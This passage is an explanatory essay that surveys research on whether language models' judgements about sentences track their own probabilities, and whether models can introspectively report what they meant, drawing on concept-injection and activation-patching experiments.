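An experimenter can test a model's use of language by comparing the string probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A sentence's string probability is how likely the model is to write it, so the correct sentence should get the higher one. She can test the model's metalinguistic judgement by showing it both sentences and asking which is better English. The sentences differ by only one word because, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues confirmed, string probability separates good sentences from bad ones well only when their messages are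 nearly the same.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in six models that are now very old, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They used four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the likelier of two last words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the";
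- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences.

Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. When Hu and Levy instead asked the models about grammar, the models did better when shown both sentences together than one at a time. The answers also agreed less with the probabilities as the task became less like predicting the next word. This is not surprising, because a model asked which word comes next is doing almost what it does when it writes.

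Other researchers had asked GPT-3 or ChatGPT about sentences, received wrong answers and concluded that the models lacked the relevant knowledge of language. Hu and Levy replied that a model may have this knowledge but be unable to report it. They compared this to the distinction linguists draw between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what she manages on a particular occasion. For example, someone who loses her way in a long sentence still knows English. Hu and Levy suggested that a model's probabilities reflect its competence and its answers to questions reflect its performance.

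Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer gives them access to the probabilities. OpenAI withdrew most of this access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Later experiments of this kind have mostly used open models, which anyone can download and run, so we can learn little from them about the strongest commercial systems.

### Whether the answers track the model's own probabilities

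In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) found that models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored higher when asked about sentences than when tested by the probabilities they assigned to them. Smaller models scored lower when asked.

But a model could do well on both tests without using the same knowledge. It might have learned to write "has" after "every child" from ordinary sentences, and to answer questions about "has" from grammar books. Song and colleagues therefore tested for privileged access by checking whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of another model with nearly the same knowledge.

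Their measure starts with a single pair of sentences. Suppose a model gives "Every child has studied" 20 times the probability of "Every child have studied". Its preference for the first sentence is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

ΔDirect = ln P(S₁) − ln P(S₂) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

To measure the preference in its answers, the experimenters ask which sentence is better, 1 or 2, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". Suppose the model gives 0.8 to the correct sentence and 0.2 to the other. The difference in logarithms is ln 4, or about 1.4. Since a model may favour whichever option comes first, they ask again with the order reversed. If the correct sentence now gets 0.6 and the other 0.4, the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. They take the average:

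ΔMeta = (1.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.9

They repeat this for many pairs and calculate the correlation between the two preferences. A correlation of 1 means the preferences rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relation. The invented figures below show why they need a second model that closely resembles the first. A positive number means a preference for the first sentence in the pair, and a negative number a preference for the second.

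| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of model A | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Probabilities of B, a near-twin of A | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Probabilities of C, an unrelated model | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Answers of model A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

A's answers correlate at 0.95 with A's own probabilities, 0.95 with B's and only 0.32 with C's. Since they match B's probabilities as well as A's own, they aren't evidence that A has privileged access to itself, though a comparison of only A and C might suggest that it does. The twins differ on pairs 2 and 3, where A's answers lean neither way. If A's answers had been 2, 1, −1 and −2, they would have correlated at 0.99 with A's probabilities and 0.71 with B's, and this gap would have been evidence of privileged access.

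Song and colleagues ran the test on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some of these models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training. Of the 1,048 sentence pairs, the analysis used the 294 that produced enough disagreement to be informative.

The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never rose above 0.25. On average, it was no higher than the correlation with the probabilities of nearly identical models, and only 0.03 higher than with those of unrelated models. Once the analysis allowed for how similar the models' probabilities were, being the same model gave no advantage.

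A second experiment tested the choice between two possible next words instead of grammar. Half of the items came from Wikipedia and news articles, and the other half were grammatical but meaningless sentences or words in random order. The experiment included nonsense because it has no correct continuation, so a model's answers and probabilities couldn't agree simply by both being right. Again, the models' answers showed no special relation to their own probabilities.

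The low correlations are strong evidence that the answers mostly don't come from the probabilities. The comparison between near-twins is less informative than it looks. Suppose A's answers came entirely from its own probabilities, but with enough noise to lower the correlation to 0.25. If A's and B's probabilities correlated at 0.95, we would expect A's answers to correlate with B's probabilities at about 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24, and a difference of 0.01 would be very hard to detect. A difference would be easier to detect with less similar models, but those comparisons showed no sign of special access either. Song and colleagues accept that other settings, such as larger closed models, might produce a different result.

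### Stress, and the case for two abilities

Hu and Levy's results suggested that probabilities are a better guide to a model's linguistic knowledge than its answers to prompts. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that this is often false for one part of language.

Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend, and nothing else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, though only the stress differs. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, each with a context that decides which sentence is right, and marked the stress with capitals, bold type, italics and other common devices. He tested 17 models with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters.

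Every model gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance. The small models did much worse when Pasternak asked them about the sentences, as in earlier studies. But some of the larger models did far better when he asked them to choose between the two sentences, and the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time. Asking whether a single sentence was acceptable worked less well. The contexts made a large difference, but the larger models still did slightly better than chance without them, so some pairs must have contained other clues.

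Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word without being asked to. Both sentences in a pair are therefore improbable as output, which obscures the difference between them. When the model only has to choose between the two sentences, the emphasis is already in its input, so it doesn't matter that the model would be unlikely to write it.

If he is right, stranger markers should reduce the accuracy of the probabilities more than that of the choices. Pasternak tested this by putting random strings of symbols, such as dollar signs and colons, around the stressed word. The probabilities did lose more accuracy. Choosing clearly beat them in five cases with the usual markers and in twelve with the random ones. The probabilities still beat chance in every model, which suggests that the models had learned something about stress that doesn't depend on particular typography.

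A sentence can get a low probability because of its style or because few people want to convey its message. This is a problem for the idea that string probability simply shows a model's competence.

If Song and colleagues are right that models don't consult their own probabilities when they judge sentences, Pasternak sees two equally plausible explanations. The judgements may rest on factual knowledge about language, comparable to knowing a bread recipe, in which case they would be weak evidence of linguistic ability. Or a model may use different knowledge to interpret the text it receives than to produce more text. Asking it about a sentence would then test something like comprehension, while measuring its probabilities would test something like production.

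This would matter when a user asks a model what it meant, because the model's sentence is then part of its input, and the model would interpret it as any other reader does.

Pasternak's results are compatible with this view but don't require it. He explains that asking a model works better than reading its probabilities because unusual emphasis distorts the probabilities. That explanation would hold equally well if a model had a single body of knowledge about stress. To tell which is right, one would have to check whether a model's choices and its probabilities go wrong on the same sentences once the effect of style is removed.

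### Sentences about themselves

Judging whether a sentence is true involves its meaning. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) collects 200 examples in which a sentence makes a claim about itself. One begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The true ending is "is", because adding a word makes the existing "is" second-last. A tempting but false ending is "sentence", which is second-last only until a word is added.

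Each example has a true ending and a false one. The first test measures whether the model gives the true ending a higher probability. In the second, the model judges whether a finished sentence is true. On both tests, the open models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, except for some that often failed to give a clear verdict. GPT-4 scored between 59% and 66% at judging, depending on the method, while people scored between 89% and 93%. GPT-4 was the only model that was consistently better than chance, but OpenAI did not supply the probabilities needed for the first test, so there is no comparison between what GPT-4 would write and what it judged to be true.

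Thrush and colleagues also rewrote 95 of the examples so that each made its claim about "the following sentence" instead of itself. Most models did no better on these, so their main difficulty was with tasks such as counting words and finding letters, which are hard for a program that receives text as numbered tokens. GPT-4 improved by 12 percentage points on one measure, but its gains on the others were within or close to the margin of error.

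Such scores can give credit for a correct answer based on wrong reasoning. One sentence given to GPT-4 claimed that the digit "1" appeared in it "exactly 1 plus one times", which is true because the digit appears twice. GPT-4 judged it true, but on the grounds that the digit appeared once and the word "one" appeared once. Thrush and colleagues say that this answer arguably shouldn't have received credit. They collected the scores in January 2024, before models were commonly trained to write a reasoning trace, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

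### Judging their own products

If a model has written a good story, one would expect it to be able to answer simple questions about it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) put forward the hypothesis that models often can't, because they learn to produce expert work without first learning to understand it. Let g be how well someone produces a kind of text and u how well they understand it. For a task t, the hypothesis is

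g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large number. In words, a person who writes as well as the model will understand what she writes considerably better than the model does.

The researchers first tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could pick the right answer from a list in tasks where they could also write one. In 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were on a different topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Task difficulty may partly explain this gap, since writing one of many acceptable summaries is generally easier than picking the only correct one from a list where the others are subtly wrong. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people faced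 the same difference and did well at both.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, researchers had models write texts, kept the ones that people judged correct, and asked the models questions about them. GPT-4, for instance, wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about it, answered that they had sketched only one design. The models often made errors of this kind, and people did better with the same texts. The researchers didn't measure how well people understand their own writing, but assumed they would score near-perfectly. This seems reasonable for simple questions about a paragraph that the writer can reread.

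In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite failure, in which a model describes a concept correctly and then misuses it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to produce text with this scheme, it used words that did not rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that they did not rhyme.

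Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why a short exam is a good test of people. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the mistake. An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to every string that it counts as valid and 0 to every other string, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S is f* itself. A short exam can be a keystone only if people have a limited range of misunderstandings. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, its interpretation may agree with f* on all of S and still differ from f* elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were supposed to look prosperous from a distance.

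They used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing an example and at changing a given text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The researchers also report a rate of 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example. This rate is double the actual error rate, scaled so that guessing would score 1, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time.

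It is less clear that these errors reveal a strange interpretation of the concepts. A person can know what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still write one with a bad tenth line. She can also define a psychological bias correctly and disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post is an example of it, which was one of the tasks. So a correct definition predicts correct use in people less reliably than the argument assumes. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o judged its own text correctly, which suggests that it could tell what rhymes but failed to use this when writing. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherence within the models, not only to mistaken ideas of the concepts.

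In the story about the house, the writing was good but the comment on it was wrong, while with the rhyme the writing was wrong but the comment was right. So a user can't infer that a model will be good at commenting because it is good at writing, or the reverse. But these failures don't prove that the model has a separate body of knowledge for each task, because each has its own difficulties. To write rhymes, a model has to choose words that lead to a rhyme at the end of a later line, and to answer a question about a story, it has to find the right detail. People, too, can recognise a good tune that they could never have composed.

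### A sentence that is odd to assert

The sentences in Moore's paradox, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", are odd to assert although they could easily be true. To explain the oddness, one has to consider what speakers do when they assert something. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences to test whether models' judgements about speech depend on their expectations about speakers.

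They selected 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated, and attributed them to a fictional speaker called Robin. They paired each one with three continuations: an ordinary one ("but that's okay"), a paradoxical one ("but I don't believe that") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). Twelve models judged whether what Robin said made sense. Taken together, they accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the paradoxical ones less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. No family of models accepted the paradoxical sentences more often when they were reworded, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

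In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read aloud a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. This is perfectly sensible, because she hasn't asserted that the gate is closed. The models accepted the sentence much more often in this setting, by 53 percentage points when they wrote a reasoning trace first and by 40 when they didn't. The setting might simply have made them more lenient, so Zheng and colleagues included two controls:

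- For the ordinary sentence, acceptance rose by only 6 points with a trace and 15 without.
- For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half is not on the worksheet, it fell by 4 points with a trace and rose by 10 without.

A model could produce this pattern by working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say, or by remembering what philosophers have written about the paradox. To distinguish these, Zheng and colleagues used a theory of communication in which a listener works backwards from what a speaker would say:

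L(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × S(sentence | situation)

Here S is the probability that the speaker would say the sentence in a given situation, and P is the probability of that situation before the sentence is heard. L is the probability the listener assigns to the situation after hearing the sentence. If S is zero for some situation, L must also be zero, whatever P is.

The researchers described 12 situations to each model and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four things in each situation. The answers gave them the model's S. To get its L, they separately told the model what Robin had said and asked which situations she might be in.

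In one situation, Robin has checked and has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. She might know that a glass skywalk has passed its inspections and still be convinced that it will give way. Most of the models predicted that Robin would say it is not safe, and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when told that Robin had said a sentence like the second, the same models treated this situation as a possible explanation, although by the formula they should have ruled it out.

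Such mismatches were common. Without a reasoning trace, the models in each family accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out for the speaker. With a trace, the range was 27% to 58%. Each of the 12 models took the test with and without a trace, and the listener's judgements fit the speaker's completely in only 4 of these 24 cases.

The traces suggest that the models relied on a learned rule. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the traces from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the sentence had no context, the models rejected it in 70% of all traces after naming the paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because a trace may not match what the model computed.

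The 12 situations included better explanations for Robin's odd remark, such as that Robin was reading aloud or teasing a friend. This weakens the objection that a listener told about the remark has to find some explanation, even an unlikely one, though the objection has some force.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment never measures what a model itself would assert. S is the model's judgment about what Robin would say, and L is its judgment about why she said it, so the mismatch is between two kinds of comment. To measure use, one could calculate how likely the model is to write the paradoxical sentence in its own replies. The result is also limited because the experiment included no developer's flagship model. Eleven of the twelve models were open models with at most 36 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5.

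To judge these sentences well, a model must also distinguish the fact that the gate is closed from Robin's belief about it. Suzgun and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. Suppose a user writes "I believe that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" and asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, although the belief is false. A model that answered "No, Gödel proved it" would be answering a question about mathematics instead of one about her belief. If it made the same mistake with its own earlier sentences, it would answer a question about what a sentence meant by saying who proved the theorem.

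### What would show that comment and use have one source

High scores on tests of both a model's writing and its judgments about grammar wouldn't show that the two are connected, since a model can learn good grammar from novels and good answers about grammar from textbooks. The same unusual mistakes in both would be better evidence. For example, a model might regularly write "between you and I" and, when asked, judge it better than "between you and me". That would suggest a connection, unless the training text contained both the error and people defending it.

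Experimenters can rule this out by teaching a model something new. They could train two copies of a model on stories containing an invented word, "blick", which always applies to sleeping birds in the first copy's stories and to birds in flight in the second's. No story would explain or comment on the word. The experimenters would then ask each copy, in a new conversation, what "blick" means. If each gives the meaning that fits its own stories, its answer must depend on what it learned from seeing the word used. The copies would also be nearly identical except for a large, known difference, which would avoid the problem of the tiny gap in Song and colleagues' test. The experimenters should require an immediate answer, because a copy could otherwise write sentences with "blick" in its reasoning trace and work out the meaning from them, as any other reader could.

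Even this would not show that the model uses the same internal state to write the word and to explain it. To test that, researchers would have to interfere with the state. They could erase information about grammatical number, as Lasri and colleagues did, but in a larger model that they could also ask which of two sentences has the right verb. Suppose that before the erasure the model writes the right verb 95% of the time and chooses the right sentence 90% of the time. If both figures fall to about 60%, while erasing a similar amount of unrelated information changes neither, then its writing and its judgements depend on the same state. If only the first figure falls, its judgements must have some other source.

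## Can a model report what it meant to say?

The hidden states from a model's earlier sentence might hold information about what it was going to write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed these hidden states without changing the text to test whether models use this information when asked "What did you mean?"

### A word the model didn't choose

Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote their answer himself, which is known as prefilling, using a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether they had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident, but anyone reading the conversation could have seen that "bread" was out of place.

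He therefore repeated the test with a change that no reader could see. He added a vector v for the concept of bread to the model's hidden states at the tokens of the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. This technique is called concept injection. To get v, he recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words:

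v = state(bread) − average state(other words)

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Since v comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, adding it should make the model's earlier states look as if it had been planning to say "bread". After the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and it made up reasons why bread had come to mind.

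Lindsey tried 50 pairs of sentences and words on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Anthropic has since released several newer models. The share of replies that called the word an accident fell most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and by smaller amounts in many others. He subtracted the fall he got from injecting an unrelated word. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, while the model was reading the question about it, had no similar effect.

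The model's answer therefore depends partly on hidden states it computed before the word appeared. If the model had worked out its answer from the words alone, the injection would not have changed the answer. But the injection also made the answer false, because Lindsey, not the model, had chosen "bread".

It is also unclear whether the hidden state the model consults is an intention. Lindsey suggests that it may be the model's earlier prediction of the next word. The model would then be checking whether "bread" was likely at that point, and "I meant to say it" would report that the word was likely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and still deny that the model meant anything.

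### Swapping one request for another

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a related test on an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They paired vague requests, such as "think of a food and explain why it is interesting", with specific ones, such as "describe haggis". The model answered the vague request and then reported whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the researchers began the answer with "Haggis is", or with a similar opening for one of four other topics, the model assigned a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to reporting that someone else had written the opening.

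They then replaced the stored information that the model's attention reads from the vague request with that from the request about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, the swap could also make it report tampering that had not happened, in all eight topics they tried. The swap had these effects even when made after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare its answer with the stored information only when it has to report.

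G. and Lindsey take the stored information to include the model's intention to write about a topic, but it also includes the request itself. A model that has in effect received a request about haggis should treat "Haggis is" as a natural opening and an answer about pizza as out of place, even if it has no access to any plan. Asking the model to copy out the request after the swap would help show which explanation is right. Lindsey made a similar check in the "bread" experiment by measuring whether the model could still copy out the sentence, so that experiment is better evidence that models use something besides the text.

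The study also found that chatbots' predictions of the next token are more concentrated on a few options when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, even without being asked to treat the two differently. Llama apparently doesn't use this difference in its report. G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into two parts, one of which lay along the internal directions that track surprise and uncertainty. That part left the model's report unchanged, and the other part reproduced the whole effect.

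### What counts as introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to demonstrate introspection:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this dependence doesn't run through text that the model has already written.
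- Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state before or while it describes it, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

A model that says it is a neural network is accurate, but its answer may be ungrounded because it could have learned this from training. A model that infers it is preoccupied with the sea from several sentences it has written about the sea fails the third criterion.

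Lindsey explains the fourth by imagining that someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating units that make it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any case, and the stimulation then makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate and has the right kind of cause, but the model produced it without detecting its own internal state.

Lindsey looks for indirect evidence that models meet this fourth criterion, and doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model does. He asks questions that a model can't answer just by saying whatever word is active. For example, a push towards saying "bread" doesn't by itself produce the answer that "bread" was intended.

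### Detecting an injected concept

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they detected one. A response counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and wrote coherently. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary Claude models never reported an injected thought.

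In one strange failure, after Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", a model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Models that had only been pretrained did no better than their rate of false alarms would predict, so later training seems to matter.

Perhaps the injection only makes a model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to have detected a thought is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey tested this by telling Opus 4.1 to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected it, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

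The 20% figure doesn't measure how often a model can correctly say whether it meant a word. In Opus 4.1, injections worked best about two thirds of the way through the network in the experiment that produced this figure, but slightly past halfway in the "bread" experiment. Lindsey concludes that the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

A model's answer can also depend on how the question is put. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model could detect a concept that researchers had injected earlier in the conversation. By default, the injection barely affected the model's answers. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of the injections, with false alarms in 0.8% of cases. A model that can't say what it meant may therefore have the relevant information but fail to use it.

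### What an outsider could have worked out

An accurate self-report is more informative if an outsider couldn't have produced it. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and another to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which they took as evidence of privileged access. But Song, Mahowald and Hu later found no such advantage in judgements about grammar.

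*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a model could do well on Binder's test by simulating itself. Asked whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, it can work out the answer and check the first letter. Another model that tried this would get its own answer, which might be different.

Simulation could also help a model say what it meant. A model that has written "Peano" through an unlucky draw could reconsider the question, get "Gödel", and correctly say that it hadn't meant "Peano". It would be right about what it had been most likely to write, even though it had only worked out what it would write now.

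Other self-reports need no special access. Comșa and Shanahan found that after writing a sentence, a model could correctly say whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, was high or low. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation by Song, Lederman and colleagues, which is that the model was judging by the style of its text. When they asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and when they asked for a "factual" sentence, it generally reported a low one. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

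Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection by comparison with other observers. The process must give more reliable information about the model's internal states than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. This limit is needed because someone with a copy of the model and enough computing power could recompute all of its hidden states. Aoki and colleagues use a simpler test for privileged access, which requires that the model can get the information from its internal states but an outsider who sees only its input and output cannot reliably recover it.

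Singh and colleagues found that some apparent evidence of introspection fails this kind of test. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups by a measurement of a model's own hidden states. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model's success seemed to show that it could read its own states.

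But the groups also differed in ways that were visible in the text. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the tokens before the model processes any context. In one version of the task, these classifiers matched or beat the model. In another version, the researchers arranged the groups so that they still depended on the hidden states but no longer on an obvious feature of the text, such as whether the action was wrong. The model then did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

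They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to report how strongly they held a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. For the fact learned in training, Llama 3 70B chose the right answer out of three 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the names in the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", got 50%. Llama may still have had access to its states, but the task can't show that it did.

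### Why privileged access may not be enough

An outsider who reads only the text couldn't detect a concept injection, because the injection doesn't change the text. However, Singh and colleagues argue that a model could identify an injection by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting anything about its own states in particular. In Lindsey's experiment, the unusual trials were exactly the ones with an injection.

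They therefore added trials that left the model's hidden states unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the models could report only an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. This is weak evidence against them, since neither option describes a manipulative prompt. The researchers then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and mostly reported an injection, while Qwen-3-32B mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed with three options, although it had done fairly well with two. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported any intervention.

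These failures aren't purely failures of introspection, because the manipulative instruction was in the prompt, and a careful reader with no access to the hidden states could have pointed it out. The models may have had trouble with the task itself. Singh and colleagues also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

They also argue that a model could pass the test without introspecting. Every task a model performs uses its hidden states. When it judges whether a film review is positive, for instance, it uses internal states that track the review's tone, but nobody would say that it is introspecting about them. Similarly, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its hidden states became unusually large, and its reports might be very reliable even though it was only reacting to a number.

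So Singh and colleagues require a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another of the system's internal states. They compare it to reflection in computer programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. In the "bread" example, the first-order state makes the model likely to say "bread", and a second-order state would represent that the model had been going to say it. To show that a model has both, researchers would need evidence that one can be disrupted without the other. For example, they might damage the second-order state and find that the model still chooses its words normally but can no longer report which ones it intended.

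*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts detecting an anomaly as a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the anomaly is internal and the report meets Lindsey's criteria. The disagreement is partly about what the word "introspection" means. A user who only wants to know whether a model's reply was tampered with could rely on the simple program if someone had measured its error rate. But the program couldn't tell her what the model was going to say.

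### Noticing something without knowing what it is

A model can detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. They identified the right concept at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, respectively.

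The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, about 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to say that word.

Two other results support this. When the model's earlier reply contained the injected word, the model improved more at identifying the concept than at detecting the injection. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, identification dropped sharply, while detection was much less affected.

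Some of the detections are probably not genuine. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards saying yes doesn't explain all of those reports.

A general sense that something is wrong can't explain the experiment with "bread", because the injection made the model less likely to say that the word was an accident, and it had to match the word to do so. But the word was already in the conversation, so the model only had to recognise a match, not name an unknown concept. A model might therefore do better with "Did you mean the bird?" than with "What did you mean by 'kiwi'?" The user would also have to ask about the fruit in a separate conversation, because the model might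 agree with whatever she suggested.

### Where the reports come from

Zou and colleagues traced how a report of an injection arises inside three small open models. They showed each model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected token. They looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own reply. On average, the models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures come from concepts that the researchers selected because the models located them well.

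The models used two groups of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When Zou and colleagues made the later heads attend to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead. This is good evidence that the reports have an internal cause. But the task never required a model to say which concept it had detected, so the experiment doesn't show how a model could report the content of an intention.

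*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studied reports with more content, in an experiment much like the proposed one with the invented word "blick". The researchers trained a model to make choices for fictional characters. For example, it might learn to choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa by giving certain weights to noise, price and three other features. The weights were never stated in training. In a new conversation, the researchers asked the model to state them and compared its answer with the weights implied by its choices.

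Early in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report. Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, one in each pair built on the early version and the other on the late version. They estimated how much each internal component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution were more similar in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others.

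So an accurate report can share internal causes with the behaviour it describes. But the accurate and inaccurate models came from different versions, which weakens the evidence because the greater similarity could be an effect of longer training. The weights are also lasting preferences, so a model that can state them may still be unable to say what it meant by a word on one occasion.

Researchers at Anthropic asked more generally which internal states a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), introduces a method for finding them called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to a hidden state at one layer affects the final hidden states at the same token and at later ones:

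J = average of ∂(final hidden state) / ∂(hidden state at this layer)

The average is over many positions in 1,000 texts. Since the final hidden states determine which tokens the model is likely to write, the researchers can use J to find the internal pattern that tends to make the model say a given word, now or later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. It covers only words that are single tokens, so the basic method would miss a name such as "Peano" if the model splits it into several tokens.

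Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. In one, researchers asked Claude to think silently of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered, and when the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Claude's report was therefore grounded in the state that the lens had found. But Claude could have just named the active word, as in Lindsey's example of "love", so the experiment doesn't show that Claude represented the fact that it was thinking of a sport.

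In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, Claude wrote fluent Spanish. Its answer came from a state that it didn't need for writing in Spanish. According to Anthropic, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and Claude still writes fluently without it. A model may therefore be unable to report much of what determines its choice of words.

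### Telling a report from a good guess

If a model has written about Kim's aviary and then writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", it could say that "kiwi" means the bird either by reporting an intention or by making a good guess. Researchers can't tell these apart by comparing runs of an unaltered model in which it wrote the same text with different intentions. Chance affects only which token the program draws, so two runs with the same text have the same hidden states.

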